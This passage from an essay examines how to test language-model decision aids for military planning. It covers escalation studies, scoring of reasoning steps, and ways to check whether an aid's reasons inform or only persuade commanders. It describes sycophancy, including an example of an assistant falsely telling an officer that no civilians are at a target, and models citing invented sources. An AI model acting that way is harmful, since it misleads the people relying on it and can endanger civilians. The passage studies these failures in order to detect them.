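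These studies count escalation as failure. Few people would object when the escalation is an unprovoked nuclear strike, but smaller steps are harder to judge. A model that never advises raising the alert would score perfectly on escalation and could leave an army unready for an invasion. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) instead compared models with national security experts in a US–China crisis, and found that the models could be more aggressive and that changes in the scenario affected them strongly. This comparison can expose caution as well as aggression, but a model that differs from the experts isn't necessarily wrong. In Rivera's study, a language model worked out the consequences of each action, so those results were subject to the same kind of weaknesses as the decisions.

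The findings still help an army decide whether to ask a language model about escalation at all, but they can't show whether a particular recommendation to raise the alert is wrong, because raising the alert is sometimes right.

### Scoring the argument

Pan and colleagues offer another way to score an output when nobody can check the answer. Since language models write out the steps toward a conclusion, testers can score the steps. Pan and colleagues define "reliability of reasoning" as the probability that, under stated conditions, those steps:

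- are sound, given the available information
- rest on checked sources and not on invented premises
- are complete enough for the task
- don't contradict one another across separate runs when the system claims to be certain

By this definition, a correct answer that follows from an invalid argument is still a failure. This is a harsh standard for a label. If the aid correctly labels a lorry as a launcher but cites a made-up report from the depot, the commander may care mostly that the label is right. The definition is more attractive for plans, because somebody can check the argument before the result is known.

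The definition brings the two kinds of knowledge closer together but doesn't quite merge them. Suppose testers find that 90% of an aid's arguments for its routes are sound. This is knowledge of failure, since it gives a failure rate under certain conditions, but the failures are faults in the aid's reasons. The commander can't tell from the rate whether the argument in front of her is one of the unsound 10%. To find out, she or her staff must read it and look up its sources, as the testers did. She can't check the launcher aid the way its testers did, because they knew what each vehicle was and she doesn't.

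The steps also need not have produced the answer. Pan and colleagues count an unfaithful account as a fault in a system, but none of the four conditions requires a faithful one. The conditions mostly measure the quality of the supporting reasons.

A plan can be sound given the available information and still fail, for example by sending a column to a bridge that collapsed an hour ago. Long arguments are also less reliable than their individual steps. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of being sound, and the faults are independent, the chance that all ten are sound is only about 60%. Someone also has to judge each step, and judges may disagree, as Lafuente-Mercado's planners did.

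### Aids that agree too readily

Some aids may change their answers to suit the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. Jonathan Kwik, the lawyer who wrote with Van Engers on opaque weapons, has studied it in military assistants. He told van Turennout for *AI in the battlefield* that language models "tend to be people-pleasers". In his example, an officer hopes to hear that there are no civilians at a target, and the assistant tells him so, although a family has just moved in to shelter from the bombing.

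In that example, someone could check the answer by looking inside the building. There is no such check when the officer asks which of two plans is better, and the usual substitutes may not expose sycophancy. The plan may be viable. Repeated runs will agree with one another as long as the officer keeps his opinion. If the testers ask officers to rate the aid's advice, sycophancy may even raise the ratings.

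Testers can measure how much a commander's opinion changes an aid's recommendations without knowing the best plan, by changing only the opinion they give it. Suppose an aid recommends the northern route in 50 of 100 planning problems. The testers then add a line saying that the commander prefers the north, and the aid recommends it in 80. If the original 50 are among those 80, the other 30 recommendations come from her stated preference, so three in eight of the aid's agreements with her are not an independent second opinion.

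Kwik recommends changes to the design of these assistants, user training and operating procedures. One simple procedure is for the commander to ask for the aid's advice before revealing her own view. This can be difficult because her orders and earlier questions may already have revealed it.

### Why a plan needs reasons

An error rate can often replace reasons when an aid produces labels, because the testers compared the labels with the truth. The available numbers for a plan measure whether the aircraft have enough fuel, whether planners approve, who wins under a given set of rules, or whether the aid gives the same answer each time, but none measures whether the plan is good. Knowing that 97% of an aid's plans are viable doesn't help a commander decide whether a particular plan is good. So the harder an output is to score, the weaker the claim that knowing when a system fails is enough.

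Supporting reasons help partly because they break a plan into claims that somebody can score. Suppose an aid recommends the northern crossing because the bridge is intact, the enemy's reserve needs six hours to reach it, and the column can cross in four. A drone can check the bridge. Staff can compare the six hours with how fast that reserve has moved before, and the four hours with their own exercises. Error rates are useful for claims like these, even though nobody has one for the whole plan.

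The rest of the plan is a choice, such as leaving the southern flank thinly defended in order to cross before dawn. For this the commander needs what Wood and Rebera call practical judgment. They say a targeting system might correctly identify enemy soldiers as lawful targets but miss a moral reason not to attack them. If they are right, no list of requirements, however many experts write it, will cover everything that matters in a plan. The commander has to see which risk the plan involves and decide herself whether to accept it.

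Defenders of the reliability view can fairly say that nobody scores human plans either. Armies deal with this by requiring staffs to set out their facts, assumptions and risks, which is the purpose of mission analysis. A staff officer asked about his assumptions is expected to explain them, and citing his past successes would not be an adequate answer.

A serious objection to relying on the reasons an aid gives for a plan is that they can persuade a commander without informing her, and she has few chances to find out. An analyst who sees the correct answers for labels can learn which explanations to distrust, but a commander never sees the correct answer for a plan, so she may trust a well-written argument for years. A careful reader may also find every sentence of a brief true and still not notice what is missing. The benchmark's models failed mostly by leaving things out, and they missed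 43% of the requirements that the experts considered critical.

This objection is strong against a page of smooth argument but weaker against a list of claims with sources that staff can look up. Staff can't look up what the aid left out, though, so they would do better to write their own list of what the plan must deal with before reading the aid's list, then compare the two. The aid could also generate an argument for the rejected plan, which might bring out facts that the first argument omitted.

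An army could test whether a decision aid's reasons inform officers or merely persuade them, without knowing the best plan. It could plant a definite flaw, such as a refuelling stop at a closed airfield, in half of a set of plans, and show each plan to some officers with the aid's reasons and to others without them. If the reasons inform, the officers who read them will reject more of the flawed plans without rejecting more of the others. If the reasons only persuade, those officers will approve more of both kinds. The test wouldn't cover plans that are workable but poor, because nobody could agree on which those were.
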